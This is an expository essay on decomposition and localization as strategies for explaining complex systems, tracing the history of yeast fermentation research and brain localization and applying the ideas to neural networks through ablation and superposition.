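# Decomposition and localization as strategies for explaining complex systems, and their value for understanding neural networks

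## What it means to decompose a system and localize its functions

Decomposition and localization are two strategies for explaining how a complex system works. To decompose a system is to divide it into parts, or to divide what it does into simpler operations. To localize an operation is to claim that a particular part performs it. Biologists have used these strategies to study brains since the nineteenth century, and later applied them to cells and genes. The best-known description of the strategies is in William Bechtel and Robert Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* (1993), a philosophical study that draws on the history of biology and psychology, especially research on how yeast ferments sugar. Researchers now apply the same strategies to artificial neural networks, the trained systems behind chatbots and image recognition, but they disagree about whether these networks have the kind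 of parts the strategies need.

### Parts, operations and organization

Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation*, use how the heart pumps blood to show what goes into an account of how something works. The major parts are four chambers and four valves. The operations are what these parts do: the chambers contract and relax, and the valves stop blood from running backwards. Organization is how the parts are arranged and when they operate. The arrangement sends blood on each side from atrium to ventricle and out into an artery, and the timing depends on another part, the pacemaker. Organization can fail while the parts keep operating, as in ventricular fibrillation, when the muscle fibres of the lower chambers contract out of step with one another and the heart pumps almost nothing.

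A mechanism, in Bechtel and Abrahamsen's sense, consists of parts, their operations and their organization, which together produce some phenomenon. They add that people explain the phenomenon with a model of the mechanism, not with the mechanism itself. The model can include parts and operations that do not exist in nature.

An explanation of a complex system can start with structural decomposition, which divides the system into parts, or functional decomposition, which divides its overall activity into simpler operations. Different people often do the two, sometimes years apart. In 1952 the cell biologist George Palade used an electron microscope to describe the folded inner membrane of the mitochondrion, a small body inside the cell, several years before anyone knew what the folds were for. Biochemists can work out a chain of reactions without knowing which enzymes drive it. Localization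 joins the two accounts by assigning operations to parts. By the middle of the twentieth century, biologists had divided cellular respiration, by which a cell harvests energy from food, into three major operations and assigned each to a different place: the fluid outside the mitochondrion, the mitochondrion's interior and the folds of its inner membrane.

Successfully linking a structure to a function is evidence for both. For decades biologists suspected that the Golgi apparatus, a structure visible in stained cells, was an artefact of the stain. Palade and Albert Claude argued this in 1949, and they produced similar-looking structures from materials much like the stains. Palade later found that newly made proteins travel to the Golgi area, where the cell packs them for export. Bechtel and Abrahamsen write that once the structure had a known function, serious investigators stopped doubting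 that it existed.

Most ways of cutting up a system do not yield parts that perform operations. The philosopher Carl Craver remarks, in an example that Bechtel and Abrahamsen borrow, that one could dice any system into cubes. If we cut a heart into one-centimetre cubes, every cube would be a real part, and together the cubes would make up the whole heart. But one cube might hold half a valve flap and a piece of chamber wall, and it would perform no operation. Craver calls the parts worth finding "working parts".

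A part can have a clear function of its own and still be irrelevant to the behaviour being explained. As *Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain* notes, the engine and the gas tank help to explain how a car accelerates, while the mud-flaps and windshield wipers do not. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, therefore reserve the word "component" for a part whose activity contributes to the behaviour of the whole. Under Craver's test, a part is a component if changing it changes what the whole does, and changing what the whole does changes the part. A part that fails this test may still be a component. For example, the walls around a car's pistons stay the same while the engine runs, and a part with a backup can change without affecting the whole.

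Localizing a function does not require the working part to sit in one place or have only one use. Schierwagen (2018), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, points out that one function may depend on scattered pieces of tissue and that one piece may serve several functions, and concludes that localization is of dubious value as a research strategy. Ylikoski, in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, accepts these facts but draws the milder conclusion that the region need be neither continuous nor dedicated to one function, as long as the components' functions make sense when studied separately. Ylikoski's conclusion is the better one, because scattered tissue with an identifiable job is still a working part, though a harder one to find. The remaining requirement is still demanding, and a system could fail to meet it.

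### Heuristics and their errors

Bechtel and Richardson call decomposition and localization heuristics, a term they take from Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) treats heuristics as rules of thumb that suggest which paths to try first in a search too large to complete. He shows how much dividing a search can shorten it with the example of a safe that has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can solve the dials one at a time, in about five hundred attempts on average.

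The trick works because each click depends on one dial alone. If where a dial clicks also depended on the positions of its neighbours, the burglar would still hear clicks and set the dials one by one, but the resulting combination would not open the safe.

Decomposition and localization are called heuristics because they can lead to errors of this sort. In the book's opening chapter, *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, Bechtel and Richardson argue that people have too little memory, attention and patience to search every possible explanation, so they assume in advance what a solution must look like. This makes the search efficient, but the search predictably fails when the assumption is false. One of their examples is DENDRAL, an early computer program that identified molecules from laboratory measurements. It was fast because it considered only chemically possible organic structures,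 which also made it useless on anything else. Ylikoski summarizes heuristics as efficient, fallible and systematically biased.

Decomposition assumes that a small number of operations, interacting little, together produce the behaviour. Where that is false, the explanation tends to separate the parts too neatly and understate their interaction. According to Bechtel and Richardson, nobody can check the assumption beforehand. A researcher has to build the explanation and then see how closely it matches the system.

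The resulting explanations differ in how much interaction between parts they allow. Direct localization assigns a whole activity to one part, as Paul Broca did in 1861 when he attributed articulate speech to an area of the frontal cortex. This identifies the part that produces the effect but doesn't explain how it does so. Complex localization divides the activity into several operations, usually in sequence, and assigns each to its own part. Carl Wernicke did this in 1874 when he assigned different language tasks to different areas. Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, observes that researchers who get this far often go on to discover feedback, which leads them to the model of an integrated system, in which parts have distinct operations but depend on one another through feedback or shared products. Bechtel's example is a 1991 map of the macaque's visual system with 32 regions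 and roughly 300 connections, about a third of all those possible. The regions still appear to do different things, with some handling colour and others shape or movement.

### Near decomposability

A system can be decomposed even if its subsystems interact, as long as the interactions between them are much weaker than those within them. Simon called this condition near decomposability. *The Architecture of Complexity* illustrates it with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at the same temperature.

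A smaller building makes it possible to follow the arithmetic. Rooms A and B have two cubicles each. Cubicles in the same room exchange heat at a rate of 1 per minute, which means that each cubicle's temperature moves towards its neighbour's at a speed, in degrees per minute, equal to the difference between them. Each cubicle also exchanges heat with its counterpart in the other room, at a rate of 0.01. For the first cubicle of room A:

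change per minute in A1 = 1 × (A2 − A1) + 0.01 × (B1 − A1)

The other three cubicles follow the same pattern. Within a room, the warm cubicle cools while the cool one warms, so the gap between them closes at a rate of about 2 per minute. Its time constant, the time it takes to shrink to 37 percent of its size, is therefore about half a minute. The gap between the average temperatures of the two rooms closes at a rate of 0.02 per minute, with a time constant of 50 minutes. Here is what happens if the four cubicles start at 30, 10, 20 and 0 degrees:

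| Minutes | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 23.6 | 16.3 | 13.7 | 6.4 |
| 2.5 | 19.8 | 19.7 | 10.3 | 10.2 |
| 50 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 150 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 14.8 | 14.8 |

Simon ascribes two properties to nearly decomposable systems. The first is that over short times, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. Someone who studied room A for two and a half minutes and ignored room B would predict about 20 degrees in both cubicles and be wrong by a quarter of a degree. The second is that over long times, each subsystem depends on the others only in an aggregate way. The average temperature of room A responds to the average of room B, regardless of how the heat in room B divides between its cubicles, so one thermometer per room is enough.

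If the exchange between the rooms rises from 0.01 to 1, the gap between the rooms closes as fast as the gaps inside them, and there is no longer a period in which a room settles by itself. The rooms are also no longer the natural units, because pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 would describe the heat flow equally well.

Near decomposability is thus a matter of degree. Aggregates are at one end, because the organization of their parts has no effect on the result. For example, the number of particles in a fluid determines its concentration, however they are arranged. Integrated systems are towards the other end. Bechtel and Richardson call them minimally decomposable, because the organization of the whole helps determine what each part does.

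Simon thought that nature favours decomposable systems, and he illustrated why with two watchmakers who build watches of a thousand parts. Tempus has to start a watch again whenever the phone interrupts him. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so an interruption only undoes the one he is working on. With a one percent chance of interruption at each part, Tempus needs about four thousand times as long per watch. By the same reasoning, evolution should reach complex forms much sooner where stable intermediate forms exist. Bechtel and Richardson report an objection from the biologist Richard Levins and the philosopher William Wimsatt. Once parts live together, they can specialize and come to rely on one another, so a system that arose from stable parts may not stay decomposable. Mitochondria, for example, were once free-living organisms, but no one can now understand how they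 function without considering the rest of the cell.

### Trained neural networks

An artificial neural network is a large calculation that engineers arrange in layers, each made of many simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed rule (often replacing a negative total with zero) and passes the outcome to the next layer. Training sets the weights, also called parameters, which then stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally for a given input, so they change with every sentence or picture. Language models also contain attention heads. For each position in a text, an attention head calculates which other positions are relevant and copies information from them. A large model has many layers, each with many heads, and billions of weights.

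Engineers choose this layout, but they do not decide what any neuron or head will do. Training begins with random weights. A program repeatedly feeds in examples, measures the error in the output, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes all those changes together. The usual measure of error depends only on the output, so a network that keeps its functions in separate parts scores no better than one that mixes them, provided both give the same answers. Training also does not build the network from finished subassemblies, as Hora did with his watches, because all the weights change at once.

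A division of labour can still arise. Bechtel describes a 1991 system by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto, which had three small networks and a fourth that selected which of them would respond to each input. The task was to report either what a letter was or where it was. During training, one network took over the "where" task and another the "what" task, although the designers had assigned neither. But the designers had built the three networks as separate units, whereas in an ordinary network an investigator has to find the boundaries between components as well as what each component does.

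The most direct way to look for localized functions in a neural network is ablation, which means removing or weakening part of the network to see what changes. An investigator might, for instance, set a neuron's activation to zero. Ablation is the counterpart of a lesion in a brain, but the investigator can undo it. Physiologists learned long ago to interpret such results carefully. The psychologist Richard Gregory, whom Bechtel and Richardson cite, imagined someone who takes a resistor out of a radio, hears the radio hum, and wrongly concludes that the resistor's function was to suppress hum.

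Neural networks add a difficulty of their own, called superposition. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French. The simplest arrangement would give each feature its own neuron. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, which is a pattern of activation across multiple neurons. For example, two neurons can hold three features if their activations are treated as coordinates in a plane and the features are three arrows at 120 degrees to one another: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only one feature is present, projecting the activations onto its own arrow gives 1, and projecting them onto either of the others gives −0.5, which a neuron in the next layer can turn into zero. When two features are present together, errors appear because each reads as 0.5 instead of 1.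 If features seldom coincide, the need for fewer neurons may justify occasional errors.

The neurons in such a network are easy to identify, but they make poor working parts. Setting the first neuron to zero erases the first feature and weakens the other two by a quarter. Setting the second to zero leaves the first feature intact but makes the other two impossible to tell apart.

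## How fermentation research moved from one enzyme to an interacting system

Biochemists took about forty years to find the working parts of the system that ferments sugar in yeast. They began in 1897 with a single enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction and comes out of it unchanged. By 1940 they had a chain of about a dozen enzymes, all drawing on the same few supplies. The overall reaction fits on one line. A molecule of glucose, a sugar with six carbon atoms, turns into two molecules of alcohol and two of carbon dioxide:

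C₆H₁₂O₆ → 2 C₂H₅OH + 2 CO₂

Along the way, researchers proposed several accounts of this reaction that fitted much of the evidence and were wrong.

### The dispute over living cells

In 1789 the chemist Antoine Lavoisier measured what went into fermentation and what came out, and concluded that the products contain all the matter of the sugar. Harden (1914), in *Alcoholic Fermentation*, notes that Lavoisier's measurements had grave errors that happened to cancel out. Lavoisier did not say what causes fermentation.

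In 1837 three investigators independently proposed that yeast is alive and causes fermentation. Charles Cagniard-Latour and Friedrich Kützing relied on the microscope. The physiologist Theodor Schwann also ran an experiment, which Barnett describes in *Beginnings of microbiology and biochemistry*. Schwann boiled yeast in sugar solution in four flasks, then let ordinary air into two and air heated in a red-hot tube into the other two. Only the flasks with ordinary air fermented. Schwann concluded that heat had destroyed something in the air, and attributed fermentation to a "sugar fungus" that feeds on sugar and leaves alcohol behind.

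Leading chemists were scornful. Jöns Berzelius called the experiments worthless. Justus von Liebig and Friedrich Wöhler published an anonymous skit in which yeast was a tiny animal that swallowed sugar and excreted alcohol. Barnett suggests that their hostility came partly from their own success, since Wöhler had recently made urea without a kidney. They also had reason to doubt the evidence, since Harden reports that when Schwann's experiments were repeated, sometimes every flask fermented and sometimes none did.

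Eilhard Mitscherlich, a chemist who accepted that yeast was an organism, found a neater way to locate fermentation. He closed the lower end of a tube with a fine filter, put yeast inside, and stood the tube in sugar solution. Sugar could pass through the filter but yeast could not, and fermentation took place only inside the tube. This showed that fermentation happens where the yeast is, but not whether the yeast had to be alive. Mitscherlich thought that mere contact with the yeast's surface was enough.

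By the 1860s most researchers accepted that yeast is an organism, and the argument moved to what inside or around the cell causes fermentation. The chemist Pierre Berthelot held that cells produce a soluble ferment, which someone would eventually isolate. Louis Pasteur had tied fermentation firmly to living yeast but would not say how yeast causes it. "I confess that I am completely in the dark about it," he wrote in 1860 (quoted in UC San Diego's *Mechanistic Ideas of Life*). The obvious test of Berthelot's hypothesis was to extract the ferment from the cells, but nobody managed to do so for almost forty years.

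### Buchner's juice

Eduard Buchner fermented sugar without yeast cells in 1897, partly by accident. He was preparing yeast extracts for medical use and had added sugar as a preservative when he noticed gas bubbles. The difficulty had been breaking open the tough yeast cells without destroying their contents. *Alcoholic Fermentation Without Yeast Cells* describes his method. He ground a kilogram of brewer's yeast with a kilogram of quartz sand and 250 grams of kieselguhr, a powdery rock, until the mass turned moist. He then added water, wrapped the paste in cloth and squeezed it at 400 to 500 atmospheres. Two pressings yielded half a litre of clear yellow liquid.

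When he mixed the juice with an equal volume of strong cane-sugar solution, carbon dioxide started bubbling off within an hour and continued for days. The juice also fermented glucose, fructose and maltose, but not lactose or mannitol, which living brewer's yeast cannot ferment either. After three days, one mixture contained 1.2 grams of newly formed alcohol and a larger one contained 2.1 grams.

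Buchner had to rule out surviving yeast cells as the cause of the fermentation. Neither chloroform nor a filter fine enough to hold back every yeast cell stopped it, though the filter delayed its start by about a day. Under the microscope he saw clotted protein and no organisms. However, when he spread samples of a fermenting mixture on six gelatin plates, microbes grew on four of them. He argued that there were too few microbes to account for the fermentation, and that it had started too soon for them to have multiplied.

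He concluded that the active agent was a dissolved substance, "undoubtedly a protein", and called it zymase. This was a direct localization, and an advance on Pasteur, because chemists could now heat, filter, dilute and poison the agent as they would any other chemical. But "zymase ferments sugar" only identifies the agent. It doesn't explain how glucose becomes alcohol and carbon dioxide, which requires breaking a chain of six carbon atoms in several places and moving hydrogen and oxygen between the pieces.

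Buchner himself pointed out that familiar enzymes only split molecules by adding water, while fermentation breaks bonds between carbon atoms. He left open whether zymase belonged with the known enzymes and thought it closer to the living substance of the cell. According to Bechtel's *Building Interlevel Theories* (1986), Neumeister and Wroblewski soon argued that fermentation needs numerous enzymes. They were right, but they added that the enzymes were linked into complex structures in the cell's protoplasm. To Buchner and his allies this sounded like the old view that only living matter ferments, and they rejected the whole proposal.

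### Harden and Young: phosphate and a second fraction

The juice's fermentation rate fell sharply after a few minutes. If zymase were one enzyme working on sugar, the rate should have stayed steady until the sugar ran out or the enzyme decayed. Arthur Harden and William Young, working in London, investigated why it fell.

Earlier workers had weighed the carbon dioxide that a sample lost over long periods, which hid brief changes in the rate. Harden and Young measured at very short intervals, and Meyerhof, writing around 1918, singled this out as the step that made the course of fermentation open to analysis. Harden and Young found that the juice settled to a slow, steady rate of fermentation. When they added phosphate, the rate jumped, stayed high for a while and dropped back. Buchner and his colleague Hahn had also seen phosphate speed up fermentation, but as *Mechanism of enzyme action*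 (1929) recounts, they attributed this to the salt's alkalinity. But the extra carbon dioxide was proportional to the phosphate added, with one molecule of gas for each molecule of phosphate, so phosphate had to be taking part in the reaction.

The phosphate also disappeared from the solution. Harden and Young traced it to a compound of sugar and phosphate, hexosediphosphate, which is a six-carbon sugar carrying two phosphate groups. In 1908 they summed up their results in two equations, in which R stands for a metal such as sodium:

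2 C₆H₁₂O₆ + 2 R₂HPO₄ → 2 CO₂ + 2 C₂H₅OH + 2 H₂O + C₆H₁₀O₄(PO₄R₂)₂

C₆H₁₀O₄(PO₄R₂)₂ + 2 H₂O → C₆H₁₂O₆ + 2 R₂HPO₄

In the first equation, two molecules of sugar react with two of phosphate. One sugar molecule ferments completely, and the other becomes hexosediphosphate. In the second, water slowly breaks down hexosediphosphate and frees its phosphate. Together, the equations account for the two rates of fermentation. The first reaction runs fast while free phosphate lasts. After that, fermentation can go no faster than the second reaction releases phosphate.

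Harden and Young also showed that the juice contains at least two ingredients that ferment sugar only in combination. Meyerhof summarizes the experiment in *Über das Vorkommen des Coferments der alkoholischen Hefegärung im Muskelgewebe*. If small molecules leak out of the juice through a membrane for long enough, the remaining juice can no longer ferment sugar. Putting the small molecules back restores fermentation. Adding boiled, filtered juice works just as well, although boiling destroys zymase. The second ingredient therefore had to be small and resistant to heat, unlike a protein. Researchers called it the coferment, or coenzyme.

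This result showed that zymase was not the sole agent of fermentation. Removing either fraction stopped fermentation, so Harden and Young learned that both were necessary. But the experiment, like any ablation, did not show what either fraction did. It took two more decades to identify the contents of the coferment, which turned out to be a mixture.

Harden and Young tested whether hexosediphosphate was an intermediate between sugar and alcohol by adding it to yeast juice, where it fermented very slowly. Researchers at the time followed the rule that a true intermediate must ferment at least as fast as sugar, because a chain of reactions cannot run faster than its slowest step. Harden and Young therefore concluded that hexosediphosphate was a by-product, and that phosphate helped indirectly by making another sugar molecule unstable enough to split. Their measurements and their first equation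 were correct, but they had excluded a true intermediate from the pathway.

### The search for a chain of intermediates

With phosphate set aside, finding the intermediates between a six-carbon sugar and a two-carbon alcohol seemed to be a problem of organic chemistry. Chemists already knew that alkalis break sugar down in a test tube, and believed that the process passed through three-carbon compounds, including glyceraldehyde, methylglyoxal and lactic acid. They looked for the same compounds in yeast.

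A candidate intermediate had to occur in fermenting cells, and yeast had to ferment it as quickly as sugar. Pyruvic acid, which also has three carbon atoms, met both conditions. Researchers detected it during fermentation by adding a chemical that binds it as it forms.

Many schemes followed. The one that gained the widest acceptance came from Carl Neuberg and his colleague Kerb in about 1913:

| Step | Reaction |
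| --- | --- |
| 1 | glucose → 2 methylglyoxal + 2 water |
| 2a | 2 methylglyoxal + 2 water → glycerol + pyruvic acid |
| 3 | pyruvic acid → acetaldehyde + carbon dioxide |
| 2b | methylglyoxal + acetaldehyde + water → pyruvic acid + alcohol |

Step 2a only starts the process. Step 3 then breaks pyruvic acid down to acetaldehyde, which reacts with fresh methylglyoxal in step 2b to give alcohol and more pyruvic acid for step 3. All the atoms and hydrogen exchanges balance. This is complex localization, or at least the decomposition half of it. Textbooks still include the step from pyruvic acid to acetaldehyde.

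Methylglyoxal is not an intermediate in fermentation, and researchers had reason to doubt it from the start. Living yeast cannot ferment it, so it failed the same test that had excluded hexosediphosphate. Supporters called the failure an artefact, arguing that methylglyoxal added from outside need not behave like methylglyoxal made by the cell. This argument was sound in principle, and a version of it would have justified keeping hexosediphosphate, but researchers applied the test more strictly to that compound. They therefore rejected a real intermediate because it did not behave as expected when added to juice.

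The difference lay in what researchers expected to find. Methylglyoxal was a simple, familiar product of sugar chemistry, and it completed a chain of reactions in which everything balanced. Neuberg's scheme gave no reason why yeast juice should need phosphate, but according to Bechtel, biochemists thought highly of the scheme for twenty years. In 1932 the biochemist Karl Lohmann removed glutathione, a small molecule, from muscle extract. The extract could no longer turn methylglyoxal into lactic acid, but it still made lactic acid from glycogen, the form in which animals store sugar, so it could not have been doing so by way of methylglyoxal.

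### Muscle and the missing phosphates

Lohmann worked on muscle because researchers had realized by then that muscle and yeast do nearly the same chemistry. Without oxygen, muscle breaks sugar down to lactic acid instead of alcohol, a process called glycolysis. Before 1920, most people studied the two separately, but in 1918 Otto Meyerhof found that animal tissue contains the coferment of yeast. *Some Highlights of the Early Period of Bioenergetics* recounts that Gustav Embden and Zimmermann isolated from muscle the same sugar phosphates that Harden and Young had isolated from yeast. In 1925 Meyerhof extracted the enzymes that make lactic acid from muscle, as Buchner had done for yeast, and the National Academy of Sciences (2024) describes this as the turning point in working out the whole process.

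Researchers studying muscle paid attention to phosphate because working muscles release it. Embden noticed that his muscle juice produced equal numbers of lactic acid and phosphoric acid molecules, and that adding glucose did not increase the yield. He guessed that both acids came from a single precursor. When he added Harden and Young's hexosediphosphate in 1914, the juice made more lactic acid. Researchers were right to focus on phosphate, but their reason was partly mistaken, since most of the phosphate that a working muscle releases comes from other compounds.

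Embden's guess took almost twenty years to gain acceptance, because hexosediphosphate still fermented too slowly. In 1930 Meyerhof tried to explain this by proposing that a special "active" sugar phosphate split, while hexosediphosphate was a "stabilization stage" off the main pathway. He admitted that he had no chemical interpretation for the idea. That same year, other laboratories found two clues but did not recognize them. Fritz Lipmann and Lohmann poisoned muscle extract with fluoride, which blocks one of the later reactions, and obtained a phosphate compound they could not identify. Ragnar Nilsson found phosphoglyceric acid, a three-carbon acid carrying a phosphate, in fermenting yeast and took it for a by-product.

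In 1933, Embden combined these findings into one scheme. Hexosediphosphate splits into two triosephosphates, three-carbon sugars with one phosphate each. One of them loses hydrogen and becomes phosphoglyceric acid, which becomes pyruvic acid and then lactic acid. This was roughly Neuberg's chain with phosphates attached. Lipmann later wrote that the experimental background was "quite sketchy", and one of Embden's steps was wrong, but the scheme included as intermediates compounds that others had set aside.

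Embden did not explain what the phosphates were for. The answer came from separate research on how muscles get their energy. Most physiologists, including Meyerhof, thought that forming lactic acid powered contraction directly. The Danish physiologist Einar Lundsgaard refuted this while studying something else. He injected rabbits with iodoacetate and saw their muscles stiffen without producing any lactic acid. Isolated frog muscles treated with the same poison still contracted for a while, using up phosphocreatine, a compound that releases a lot of energy when it gives up its phosphate.

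Meyerhof and Lohmann proposed in 1932 that phosphate groups carry energy from one reaction to another. The central carrier was adenosine triphosphate (ATP), a molecule with three phosphates, which Lohmann and, independently, Fiske and Subbarow had isolated in 1929. When ATP transfers one phosphate to another molecule, it becomes ADP, which has two. Glycolysis turns ADP back into ATP. The coferment contained ATP and the molecule now called NAD. Otto Warburg worked out that NAD carries hydrogen from one compound to another.

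Most of the remaining work was to find where ATP forms. Jakub Parnas and his colleagues showed in 1934 that a compound between phosphoglyceric and pyruvic acid passes on its phosphate, and within a year it was clear that ADP receives it. Dorothy Needham then noticed that muscle made more phosphocreatine per molecule of lactic acid than this one step could support. Free phosphate also kept entering the pathway when fluoride had blocked that step. Needham predicted a second source of ATP at the point where triosephosphate loses hydrogen, and she confirmed it with Pillai in 1937. Two years later Negelein and Brömel identified the compound through which the phosphate passes.

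### The accounts for one molecule of glucose

In the full pathway, the supplies passed between steps matter as much as the steps themselves. The table shows what happens to one molecule of glucose in yeast. NADH is NAD carrying hydrogen.

| Stage | ATP | Free phosphate | NAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glucose takes two phosphates from ATP and becomes hexosediphosphate | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hexosediphosphate splits into two triosephosphates | 0 | 0 | 0 |
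| Each triosephosphate gives up hydrogen and takes on a free phosphate | 0 | −2 | 2 NAD become 2 NADH |
| Each product passes one phosphate to ADP | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Each passes its other phosphate to ADP and ends as pyruvic acid | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Each pyruvic acid loses carbon dioxide and becomes acetaldehyde | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each acetaldehyde takes up hydrogen and becomes alcohol | 0 | 0 | 2 NADH become 2 NAD |
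| Total | +2 | −2 | 0 |

For each glucose molecule it ferments, the cell uses two ATP and makes four. It also uses two NAD near the middle and gets both back at the end. In muscle, pyruvic acid itself takes up the hydrogen and becomes lactic acid, and the totals are the same. Without Needham's second source of ATP, the cell would make only two ATP and gain none overall.

Cells contain far less ATP and NAD than the sugar they process, so no step can run for long without the others. In a hypothetical drop of juice with 1,000 molecules of glucose and ten each of ATP and NAD, the first stage working alone would use up the ATP after five molecules of glucose. If every stage worked except the last, the NAD would run out after about five, because yeast recovers its NAD in the last stage, where making alcohol removes the hydrogen that the NAD has picked up.

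Now let every stage work, but let nothing outside the pathway use ATP. One molecule of glucose ferments and leaves a surplus of two ATP. The only thing in the juice that can take their phosphates is another molecule of glucose, which becomes hexosediphosphate:

glucose + 2 ADP + 2 phosphate → 2 alcohol + 2 carbon dioxide + 2 ATP + 2 water

glucose + 2 ATP → hexosediphosphate + 2 ADP

If we add the two lines, ATP and ADP cancel out, leaving Harden and Young's first equation. In the imaginary drop, the 100 free phosphates would allow about 50 molecules of glucose to ferment and leave another 50 as hexosediphosphate. Fast fermentation would then stop, with 900 molecules of glucose unused. Adding 20 more phosphates would let ten more molecules of glucose ferment and release 20 molecules of carbon dioxide, one for each phosphate, as in the experiments.

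A living yeast cell avoids this because it constantly uses ATP for growth and upkeep, which turns the ATP back into ADP and free phosphate, so all 1,000 molecules of glucose can ferment. Buchner's grinding and pressing preserved the enzymes of fermentation but stopped the growth and upkeep that used the ATP, so Harden and Young's equation accurately describes a pathway cut off from the rest of the cell.

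The same accounts show why hexosediphosphate failed its test. To ferment, each molecule needs two free phosphates and four ADP to carry phosphates away. With ten ADP in the drop and nothing to replenish them, the reaction would stall after two or three molecules. Bechtel attributes the failure to enzymes destroyed when the juice was prepared, which fits this explanation if the lost enzymes broke down ATP. How fast a compound ferments depends on supplies from other reactions, whereas the rule about intermediates was based on the assumption that each compound ferments at its own speed.

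### Three stages and a less tidy history

In chapter 7 of *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson divide this history into three stages. The first is direct localization, in which Buchner attributed fermentation to a single enzyme, zymase. The second is a complex linear model, made up of the schemes of the following decades, especially Neuberg's, in which sugar goes through a sequence of reactions. The third is the integrated system of the 1930s, in which the enzymes depend on one another for ATP, phosphate and NAD.

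The sequence from one enzyme to a linear pathway to an interacting system describes well what most biochemists accepted at each time, but the ideas themselves appeared earlier than it suggests. Neumeister and Wroblewski proposed a set of cooperating enzymes almost as soon as Buchner had named a single one. In 1908, Harden and Young proposed that phosphate enters a compound, is released and then goes through the cycle again. The best-known linear scheme came five years later, and it also contains a loop. Around 1918, Meyerhof was already describing cell-free fermentation as an interplay of many enzymes and intermediates, some of them still unknown. Researchers could think of interaction before they had exhausted the linear model, but they lacked a reason to believe that the interactions they had seen were important.

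Research on muscle gave biochemists a reason to see phosphate as central to fermentation. While they assumed that the purpose of fermentation was to make alcohol, phosphate seemed secondary. Once it was clear that muscles run on the energy in phosphate compounds, they could treat fermentation as a way of storing energy, with alcohol as the waste. It is not obvious that further dissection of yeast juice would have led them to this view. Bechtel draws a similar lesson in *Building Interlevel Theories*. Researchers who took the cell apart supplied nearly all the facts, but Embden and Meyerhof saw how the facts fitted together because they were also trying to explain what a muscle does. Bechtel adds that the nineteenth-century biologists who insisted on the importance of the living cell's organization were right, but had no method for investigating it.

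Philosophers disagree about how far the outcome counts against decomposition. White (2016), in *Decomposing complexity*, argues that Bechtel and Richardson overstate the importance of feedback. White's test is whether a part follows the same causal laws in isolation as in the whole pathway. If it does, a biochemist can study the parts separately and calculate their combined behavior, however many feedback loops there are. White thinks biochemical pathways may often fail this test because their reactions are so sensitive to context.

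Fermentation supports both halves of White's argument. The individual reactions were the same in the juice as in the cell, which is why the accounts above can be combined and why forty years of work on broken cells was useful. Their speeds differed because they depended on how much ADP, phosphate and NAD the rest of the system supplied. Harden and Young mistakenly used a speed measured in juice to decide which compounds belonged to the pathway in the cell.

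## The case for starting with simple localizations and correcting them

Zymase was the wrong answer to what ferments sugar, but it gave biochemists a definite hypothesis to test, and their tests revealed that fermentation involves phosphate and the coferment. Bechtel and Richardson regard this as the normal way to make progress on a complex system. They recommend starting with a simple localization, finding out how it fails, and adding complexity as the failures require. In *Decomposing the brain*, Bechtel (2002) accepts that early attempts to divide up the mind will probably be "overly simplistic and incorrect", but argues that neuroscientists are likely to succeed by proposing such divisions and then revising them.

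### Why a simple hypothesis fails usefully

Ylikoski, following Bechtel, argues that a researcher may learn more from a failed localization than from a successful one. A successful localization still leaves the workings of the part unexplained. Finding out why a localization failed often reveals something about how the system is organized. The fault is much harder to find when the hypothesis is complex, because a complex hypothesis can fail in so many ways.

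A wrong prediction is easier to diagnose when the hypothesis makes fewer claims. Suppose one hypothesis claims only that a certain brain area produces speech. If a patient loses that area and goes on talking, the claim is false. A second hypothesis divides speech into five operations, assigns each to an area, and links them in a sequence. It makes nine claims, five about areas and four about links. If it predicts the wrong result, any one or more of the nine could be false, which leaves 2⁹ − 1 = 511 possibilities.

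Testing even a simple localization depends on assumptions about the evidence. If a patient can still talk after an injury to the proposed speech area, the localization may be wrong, or the injury may be smaller than the doctors believed. Starting with a simple hypothesis reduces the number of possible explanations for such a result, but more than one remains.

### Gall, Broca and Wernicke

Around 1800 the physician Franz Joseph Gall proposed that each mental faculty had its own area on the surface of the brain. He listed 27 faculties, including verbal memory, destructiveness and physical love. He also assumed that a stronger faculty had a larger area and that the skull followed the shape of the brain, so he believed he could detect a person's faculties from bumps on the head.

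These direct localizations were very simple, but Gall learned little from them. He concentrated on people who had both an unusual talent or deficit and a bump or dent where his scheme required one. Researchers can learn from a mistaken hypothesis only if they look for cases that would contradict it. Gall's assumptions about skulls and sizes were also false, so his observations could not have tested his claims about the brain.

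Later neurologists kept the idea that different areas of the brain do different things, but they studied people with brain damage instead of skulls. Broca found his speech area this way, and thirteen years later Wernicke identified a second area, further back, where damage also disrupted language. Broca's patients struggled to produce words, while Wernicke's spoke fluently but often made little sense and had trouble understanding others.

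Anyone who had located language in Broca's area alone now had to explain the second area, and the difference between the two disorders suggested an explanation. Wernicke proposed that the rear area stores the sounds of words and the front area stores the movements for saying them. This model was more complex than the old one, but it also predicted a new disorder. Patients with damage to the connection between the areas should understand speech and talk fluently but choose the wrong words. Neurologists later described such patients.

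Ylikoski argues that the real strategy is complex localization, which requires much less than Gall's version, with its one "centre" for each ability. Critics of localization often target Gall's version. In complex localization, the tissue involved in an ability can be scattered, and regions can be shared. Scattering can even help, because it lets researchers locate the subtasks separately. Processing doesn't have to follow a linear sequence either, although linear sequences are easier to analyse.

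### How parts and operations check each other

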